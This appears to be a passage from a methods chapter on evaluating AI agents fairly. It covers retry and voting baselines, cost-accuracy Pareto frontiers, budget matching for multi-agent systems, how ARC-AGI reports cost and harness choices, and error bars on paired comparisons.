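Without a checker, the system can take a majority vote. If every answer is simply right or wrong, a vote of three is right when at least two attempts are right:

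0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

| Attempts | Checker, model right 60% of the time | Vote, model right 60% of the time | Checker, model right 40% of the time | Vote, model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 64.8% | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 92.2% | 31.7% |

The checker also saves money, because the system can stop at the first success. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the system makes 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts on average, while the vote always needs three. With only two possible answers, voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. When there are many possible wrong answers, the wrong attempts often disagree, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

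Independence is an optimistic assumption. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark might solve the same 60% of tasks every time and never solve the others, in which case retrying gains nothing. Most models fall somewhere in between, and the gains can continue for a very long time. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, cite the programming system AlphaCode, which solved almost no contest problems at first, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if one of the system's top ten answers was right.)

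### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the progress on HumanEval came from retrying. Several agents near the top of its leaderboard used GPT-4 inside an elaborate scaffold. They all ran the model's code on each problem's example tests but differed in what they did after a failure. LDB debugged the code, Reflexion had the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searched through alternative solutions.

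The team compared these agents with three simple baselines that used the same example tests:

- **Retry** calls the model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

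They ran every system five times. The costs are for all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call per problem | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call per problem | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
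| LDB, GPT-4 for both | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost about 70 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per problem and scored slightly lower. The warming baseline did as well as the best version of LDB for less than 40% of the price. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of the three baselines on HumanEval, so nobody had good evidence that planning, reflection or debugging had produced the gains.

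Escalation scored below a single GPT-4 call because the example tests miss some incorrect code. A cheap model's code sometimes passed these tests, which stopped the escalation, but failed the fuller tests used for scoring. The 93.6% calculated earlier assumes a checker that never passes incorrect code.

The newer GPT models may have been trained on HumanEval, which could have inflated the simple baselines' scores. The team therefore repeated the experiment with versions from June 2023. Warming still scored higher at a lower cost, with 90.6% for $3.88 compared with 83.5% for $360 for LATS.

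The paper allows that elaborate methods might still help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, where agents must fix real bugs in large software projects. HumanEval left little room to show such a benefit, since one GPT-4 call already solved nine problems in ten. But the agents' developers had chosen HumanEval to support their claims, and the claims did not hold up on that benchmark.

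### Drawing a Pareto frontier

Plotting accuracy against cost makes such comparisons easier. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both. Sorting the systems by cost and keeping each one that scores higher than every cheaper system gives this frontier. In the table above, it includes GPT-3.5, escalation, GPT-4, both versions of LDB, and warming, but not retry, Reflexion or LATS.

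Mixing two systems removes two more. Suppose a user sends a random 76% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation. The average cost and accuracy are then

0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27 ≈ $1.93

0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0% ≈ 91.2%.

This mixture costs the same as one GPT-4 call per problem and scores 1.6 points higher. By changing the proportions, the user can reach any point on the straight line between escalation and warming, so a system below that line isn't worth choosing. GPT-4 alone and the cheaper version of LDB both fall below it. This is why Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve, one that never dips below a line joining two of its points. The argument applies only to averages over many tasks, because each single problem goes to one system or the other.

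A cost-accuracy frontier needs error bars as much as a ranking does. LDB with GPT-4 is on the frontier only because its accuracy is a tenth of a point higher than warming's, at 2.6 times the cost. Over the five runs, warming ranged from 92.1% to 93.9% and LDB from 92.1% to 94.5%, so they are effectively tied on accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues say a system should be removed from the frontier only if another is significantly better on both cost and accuracy.

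Developers can also use the same plot to design agents. In another experiment, they tuned a question-answering agent for both accuracy and short prompts, whereas the usual tool tunes for accuracy alone. Running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The tuning costs money, but only once, so that cost matters less the more often people use the agent.

### More models, harder tasks

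Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, took the approach well beyond HumanEval. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. That came to 21,730 runs and about $40,000. (They also analysed the agents' logs, which belongs with the later section on failures.)

The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. It then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, for seven of the nine, but this is less impressive than it seems because the cheapest system gets onto a frontier almost automatically, with no cheaper system to beat it.

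Scaffolds affected cost as much as models did. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two points.

The team also compared low and high reasoning effort, meaning how much a model may write to itself before it answers. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, roughly half of the comparisons would show no improvement by chance, and ties would add a few more. So the result shows no reliable benefit from extra effort, but it isn't good evidence of harm. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

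Results differ for at least some newer models. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song et al., 2026) tested 23 agents, each a combination of a model and an effort setting, at October 2026 prices. Each agent reads an early design proposal for software such as Linux or Kubernetes, then lists the proposal's flaws and suggests fixes. The score depends on how well the list matches what the project's expert reviewers decided, with 1 being a perfect match.

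Eight of the 23 agents were on the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort came first with 0.447. At the "high" setting, two steps lower, it scored 0.274 for $0.47 per task, or 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost.

| Model | Medium effort | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
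| Grok 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.22 | – | – |

At medium effort these four models score about the same, so almost any of them could rank first on a leaderboard that tested each model at one setting. Grok's score would have dropped half as much if the scoring rule didn't deduct points for suggestions that contradict the experts.

Across the 23 agents, score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with cost but only 0.05 with token count. This is probably because better models cost more per token, while some weak ones generate many tokens. Equal token budgets are therefore a reasonable way to compare two methods that use the same model, but token count is a poor measure of cost when the models differ.

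### One agent or several

The question of equal budgets has caused the most argument in research on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model, or several different models, exchange messages while working on one task. They may divide the work, play different roles or criticise each other's answers. This takes extra model calls, so comparing such a system with one call to one agent doesn't separate the benefit of collaboration from the benefit of more computing.

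Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Team results ranged from an 80.8% relative improvement on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts, to a 70.0% loss on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination, since agents must condense what they know into messages and use part of the budget to write them. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because their statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance.

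The budgets in that study were only loosely equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues gave every system the same maximum number of iterations and matched reasoning tokens on average, but the single agent took 7.2 turns and the team with a central coordinator took 27.7. The newer study gives each system a fixed number of tokens per task, counting messages between agents, and stops it when they run out.

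Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, the ones a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Their questions require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They tried five kinds of team with four models. These are the averages over all models and both question sets:

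| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Agents working in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

At 100 tokens no system could reason usefully. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found the single agent best or statistically tied for best, though some ties included sizeable gaps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% on the harder question set and the single agent scored 41.9%. By 10,000 tokens the single agent's average lead over debate had shrunk to 0.6 points, so the evidence that teams are rarely worth using here is stronger than the evidence that a single agent is better.

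They also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document can't add information about the answer. A single agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as any agent that saw only M.

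The weak point of the argument is that real models don't make perfect use of what they read. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing random parts of the text with nonsense. The single agent stayed ahead with 30% of the text replaced, but with 70% replaced the agents working in sequence were clearly better, perhaps because splitting the job into steps helped to filter out the noise. When irrelevant sentences were added instead, the single agent kept its lead.

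### Which baseline supports which claim

As with tuning, a comparison can be fair without exactly equal budgets. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) states that a team's gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of the resource being compared, while a baseline that used no more is enough to rule out a gain. The paper lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Researchers should choose which of these to match before they see the results.

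In a debate, for instance, K agents answer for T rounds, and from round two onwards each agent also reads the other agents' latest answers. If the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one ordinary attempt (the prompt is the rest), the debate costs as much as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

ordinary attempts. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, that is 15 + 8 = 23 attempts. A paper that compares this debate with a single answer has given one side 23 times the budget.

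Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, five of which reported both a single answer and a baseline that combined several attempts, usually by voting. Teams of agents beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the combined attempts. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the agents' opening answers, given before they had read each other's, 74.7%. The vote also takes less compute than the debate, because the debate starts by generating the same opening answers.

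These totals don't show how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and the paper says its selection isn't a random sample. Most of the 53 lost leads were also small enough to have been noise even against the original baseline.

*PACE* includes its own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 attempts scored 58.1% using 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the experiment rules out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points.

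Another part of the experiment shows that beating a baseline with the same token budget means little if the baseline uses its tokens badly. Each of five agents saw only some of the evidence, so they had to share it to find the answer. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote using nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%, but both did worse than random guessing among the four options, which would have scored 25%. A single call with all the evidence in its prompt scored 92.5% using 777 tokens.

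### Methods that kept their lead

Some elaborate methods still lead when compared at equal cost. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that writes a short program to break a task into pieces and hands the harder pieces to copies of itself. It used 12.9 times as many tokens as the other scaffolds on average, which might have explained its lead. The researchers reran the strongest rival on each of four benchmarks with Qwen3-32B, giving it enough attempts to match DOLORES's token use and taking a majority vote. Voting changed the rivals' scores by at most 2.4 points, and DOLORES still beat them on all four benchmarks.

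This satisfies the one-way rule for tokens, but two doubts remain. First, majority voting is a weak way to combine long, open-ended answers, because they seldom match. For these, *PACE* recommends a stronger baseline, in which one more call reads all the attempts and writes a final answer. Second, the token count leaves out the human effort behind the worked examples used in DOLORES. The researchers wrote five to ten of these per benchmark by hand after thinking through similar tasks, and without them DOLORES's scores fell by 70% on average.

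Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted scores against token use for *DIANOIA* and competing methods. In DIANOIA, three agents propose solutions, the system runs the code, another agent reviews the results, and the system then repairs or combines the proposals. They tested 39 configurations on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, varying the settings of every method. DIANOIA scored 84.6% with 1.54 million tokens, while the best rival needed 7.73 million to reach 84.2%. Three other methods did not exceed 78% at any token budget.

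Only a curve can show the last result, because a single comparison at a low budget would leave open whether those methods would catch up at a higher one.

Retrying with a checker is still the obvious simple baseline. Yang and colleagues included a version that made three attempts and used the same test results to choose among them. With Qwen3-30B it got 78.4%, well below DIANOIA's 84.6%. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one attempt got 88.8%, three attempts got 97.0% and DIANOIA got 98.2%, so plain retrying produced most of the gain. Three attempts also take fewer calls than DIANOIA. A retry baseline that used as many tokens as DIANOIA would better test what the reviewing and repairing add.

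The system also depends heavily on its checker. The paper treats running the code on MBPP as a complete test of correctness, but programmers rarely have such a test. The system is much slower than a single call because the repair steps must run one after another.

The case against multi-agent systems applies mainly to teams of identical models that all read the same text and have nothing to check their answers against. These teams usually do no better than a vote. Gains are more convincing when the task splits into parts, when the agents get outside feedback such as test results, or when one agent handles the text badly.

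### Why budgets are hard to match

A model doesn't always use all the tokens it is allowed. Tran and Kiela matched the budgets they requested, but with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent, while the agents working in sequence wrote about 480 to 570. The main conclusion still holds, because the single agent did at least as well with roughly half the tokens. Prompting the single agent to think through ambiguities first often raised Gemini's scores, which suggests that it had been leaving useful budget unused. Papers should therefore report the tokens each system used as well as the limit.

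Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the teams for reading the same instructions several times, so the study matches only the tokens that models write. This is sensible for comparing how well systems reason, but it leaves out input tokens, which customers also pay for.

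Dollar cost covers both, but prices change. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when the team measured cost in dollars and for three of eight when they measured it in tokens. A price cut could therefore put an unchanged model on the frontier. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues recommended publishing input and output token counts beside the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

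They also warn against using other measures in place of price. Mistral advertised Mixtral 8x7B with a chart of accuracy against active parameters (those used for each token), on which the model appeared to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B. But in June 2024, one hosting company was charging twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama 2 13B.

Even an accurate price can mislead if people use the system differently from the benchmark. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels, with all the questions about a book in one prompt. In this setup, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the entire book. But real users ask one question at a time, so a system that reads the entire book has to reread it for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up passages was then more than 20 times cheaper, at about the same accuracy.

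### Does a cost limit hide what a system can do?

A fixed budget can make a system look weaker than it is. If a method needs $100 per task to work and the rules allow $5, the benchmark will record a failure. Some people still need to know the $100 result, such as a safety tester worried about attackers who can spend freely, or a company that would gain a lot from solving a single problem. Prices also fall, so a run that only a large laboratory can afford this year may be routine in two years.

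This is a good argument against having only a low limit. It isn't an argument for leaving out the cost. *SLR-Eval* set no limit on tokens or time and recorded what each agent spent, so readers can see both the best score and its price. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* compares systems under a fixed allowance and also runs some teams without one. (OpenAI's o3 set off a similar debate with its expensive runs on ARC-AGI, the subject of the next section.)

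The two kinds of result support different claims. "This system solved 93% of the tasks at $100 each" is a claim about what is possible and needs no comparison, but a claim that one method is better than another requires testing both on similar budgets. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that cost matters in such comparisons even to researchers who don't care about saving money, because retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea.

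Full curves of score against cost are hard to produce for expensive systems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because that one evaluation was expected to cost about $20,000. A developer can instead run the expensive setting once and the cheaper settings on all the tasks, or test every setting on a random sample of tasks. Either approach gives readers some idea of how quickly the score rises with spending.

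## ARC-AGI: a benchmark that publishes cost and test setup beside the score

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs all three tests and has published costs beside scores since 2024.

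### How cost became part of the result

In December 2024, the foundation tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on ARC-AGI-1. It ran the model with 6 samples (attempts) per task and again with 1,024. These are the results as they now stand in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Tasks | Samples | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per task |
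|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

(Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but they pass through AI companies' servers during testing, so they could leak.)

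On the semi-private tasks, the extra samples raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 12 tasks. Each additional solved task therefore cost

($456,000 − $2,680) / 11.8 ≈ $38,000.

With 6 samples, each solved task cost about $35 on average, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. Because inference budgets could now vary so much, ARC Prize made efficiency "a required metric" for reporting performance. It published both scores but accepted only the 75.7% score for its leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit.

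The table also appears to contain a mistake. Dividing cost by tokens gives $80 per million tokens in three rows, but about $600 in the row for 6 samples on the public tasks. OpenAI had no public price for o3-preview, so the foundation used o1-pro's price in March 2025 and switched to o3-pro's $80 that December. It probably forgot to update this row. At $80 per million, the run would have cost $8,880, or $22 per task instead of $167.

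Readers can find and correct this error only because the benchmark publishes token counts. At $600 per million tokens, the most expensive semi-private run would have cost $3.42 million instead of $456,000.

On the semi-private tasks, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one, which matches the ratio of 1,024 samples to 6. On the public tasks, it used only 86 times as many. Perhaps some public tasks got fewer samples, or one of the token counts is wrong.

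Cost and token counts don't show how a model was trained. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and the foundation had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available at test time. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

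At high effort, the new o3 answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 82% came from an unusually easy subset.

The price of a similar score has since fallen sharply. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low effort setting for $0.67 per task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). o3-preview's 87.5% cost about 6,800 times as much per task. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes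 nor the benchmark.

### What the testing policy covers

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* covers many of the items that earlier sections asked for, though not all of them:

| What readers need | What the foundation does |
|---|---|
| Cost | Reports it at retail prices |
| Settings and scaffold | Labels the reasoning effort and harness, and publishes the test code and model configurations |
| Tools | Leaves them off by default and declares any exception |
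| Individual results | Publishes outputs, durations, costs and scores for public tasks, and replays of ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Missing results | Says when it leaves out a reasoning level, and why |
| Variation between runs | Uses one run, with no averaging |
| Training data, training compute and tuning | Sets no requirement to report them |

Independent academics review the policy. AI companies are among the foundation's donors, but they cannot delay or edit results, and the foundation discloses their support.

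The most serious omission the foundation could fix itself is repeated runs, which the next section discusses in general. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores up to 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on them, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 and Fable is two or three tasks, so a second run could easily change the order. Repeating every run would be expensive, but the foundation could repeat a few and publish how much the scores typically vary.

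The foundation can't see most training data, so it looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. This requires knowing which set is harder. In April and June 2026, the foundation described the public ARC-AGI-3 games as easier than the semi-private ones. The policy now describes the public games as harder. If the difficulty of the two sets is that uncertain, comparing their scores gives only weak evidence of whether a model has overfit.

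### The $10,000 cap

The policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also has a note that it shows only systems below that amount. Yet the foundation has published many results that cost more. Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit in June 2026, and the foundation promised a hard maximum per game from then on. In September, it published twelve runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

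As written, the policy's cap contradicts the published results. The cap might apply only to what the foundation itself pays, since AI companies can donate credits while the published costs use retail prices, but the policy doesn't make that distinction.

Strictly enforcing the cap would have kept all the Astra results from the public. The foundation handled o3-preview better by publishing the expensive run and clearly stating that it exceeded the limit.

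ARC-AGI-3 has another limit, on actions. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A model that took five times as many actions as the baseline would earn only 4% for the level anyway. However, players must complete the levels in order, and later levels carry more weight. A model stopped on the third of five levels also loses the chance to score on the last two, which make up 60% of the game's score.

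The foundation's annual competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, limits spending in advance by fixing the hardware and running time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports public leaderboard scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, with four L4 GPUs in twelve hours, and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, with one RTX PRO 6000 in nine hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

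Because the hardware is fixed, entrants can't win by spending more during the test, and no one has to convert tokens into dollars. But entrants can spend as much as they like on preparation, and the format excludes closed models that run only on their developers' servers.

### One model, two harnesses

The foundation originally wanted to keep special harnesses, or scaffolds, off its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a scaffold and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such scaffolds contain human knowledge of particular games and don't make a model better at new ones.

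A minimal harness can also put some models at a disadvantage. At first, each model saw only its own previous reply when it chose the next action. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, so they had no notes to use in the next step. In June 2026, the foundation changed the prompt to explain that the reply would carry forward. It did not retest six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, so scores before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

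OpenAI raised a broader objection in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's hidden reasoning after each action. OpenAI turned on two general features of its API, one that keeps the reasoning between requests and another, called compaction, that summarises old material when a conversation gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the resulting score of 38.3% with the model's official 7.8%. The two scores probably come from different sets of games, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8 and OpenAI's title claims only a tripling.

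François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general features that are available to all API users, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation now tests models in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI are the two features above.

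ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of both on the 55 semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
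| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

These scores measure how efficiently Astra played, so 62.7% doesn't mean it finished 62.7% of the games. A model could get that score by finishing every game with about 26% more actions than the human baseline on each level, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest.

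With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also saved computing, and the most expensive run with it cost less than the cheapest run without it, so no standard run is on the Pareto frontier. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for an earlier scaffold built by the company Poetiq, which used more computing to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and increased the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

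Astra also tended to cost less at higher reasoning effort, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, and every turn costs money. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

The table doesn't show how much each of the adapter's two features contributed, because every run with the adapter used both. At the "none" setting there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that keeping and summarising the conversation caused much of the gain, at least at that setting. An ablation with each feature alone would test this. With the standard harness, Astra also did much worse at low effort than at "none", and readers can't tell from single runs whether that was chance.

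The 99.9% is also the best of six runs. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists had 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The launch text used the higher score from the "high" setting. The choice of run makes little difference here, since the worst of the six runs with the adapter scored 96.7%.

### Comparisons across harnesses

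OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but that sentence doesn't name the harness. Many news reports compared this score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. So 55 of the 92 points between the reported scores came from changing the model, and the other 37 came from changing the harness as well. TNW later pointed out the mismatch and admitted that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

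Some outlets got this wrong, but the headline of Buntz's report (2026) in *Research & Development World* put the standard score first and also mentioned the adapter.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it the same kind of help, so the adapter alone doesn't explain Astra's 99.9%. Any developer who uses OpenAI's API can also use the features. Someone deciding whether to build a product on Astra would probably use them, so the adapter score is more useful to that person.

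The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same interface. But identical conditions don't suit every model equally well, just as different optimizers need different weight decay. A model trained to rely on its hidden reasoning loses more in the standard harness than one that writes good notes. A company can reasonably publish only its adapter score if it states that the score is for the model together with its memory system.

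By November 2026, the choice of harness determined which model came first. Faisal and the foundation's results list give these scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads in the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to show much about which model is better, but the standard scores still differ by up to 31 points.

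The foundation promised to label the harness for each result. Its article on Astra does this, but its results list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, with no harness or cost beside either score. A reader who compares the two scores will repeat the journalists' mistake.

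## Testing whether a gain survives changes of seed, prompt, test setup and machine

ARC Prize runs each model once per configuration, so nobody knows which of the small gaps on its leaderboard would survive a second run. Repeating a run is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when you vary choices the claim isn't supposed to depend on. For example, if a company says its agent is better at fixing bugs, the advantage should survive a different seed and a machine with a different amount of memory.

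*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites three studies that raised this concern before today's language models. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomness in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, made published improvements hard to interpret. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable, and Bouthillier and colleagues showed that the data sample, starting weights and hyperparameters could all change the outcome of a comparison.

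Some of these checks need new runs, while others need only the saved results:

| What varies | How to test it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Calculate a standard error over items; leave out one dataset at a time | New analysis |
| Grader or scoring rule | Score the saved outputs again in another way | New analysis |
| Seed | Run the same system again, or train it again if the claim is about training | New runs |
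| Prompt wording | Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | New runs |
| Hyperparameters | Test a range of values for each method | New runs |
| Scaffold | Test the models in at least two scaffolds | New runs |
| Hardware | Use another type of machine or other memory and time limits | New runs |

The version numbers of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, reflect this distinction. Since version 4.0, developers must rerun their agents when the first number changes but only have to regrade saved work when the second changes. They don't have to do either when the third changes.

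### Comparing two methods on the same items

Suppose an old method gets 350 of 500 items right and a new one gets 365, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. Behind those totals are four groups of items:

| | New method right | New method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old method right | 325 | 25 |
| Old method wrong | 40 | 110 |

The new method fixes 40 items and breaks 25. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing such results item by item. Give each item +1 if the new method fixes it, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the gain, here 15/500 or 3.0 points, and its standard error is

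√((share fixed + share broken − gain²)/n) = √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. Two equally good methods would differ by this much about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% level.

The new method may still be better. If the true gain were 3 points, a test of this size would fail to reach significance at the 5% level slightly more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching it, the researchers would need about 1,100 items.

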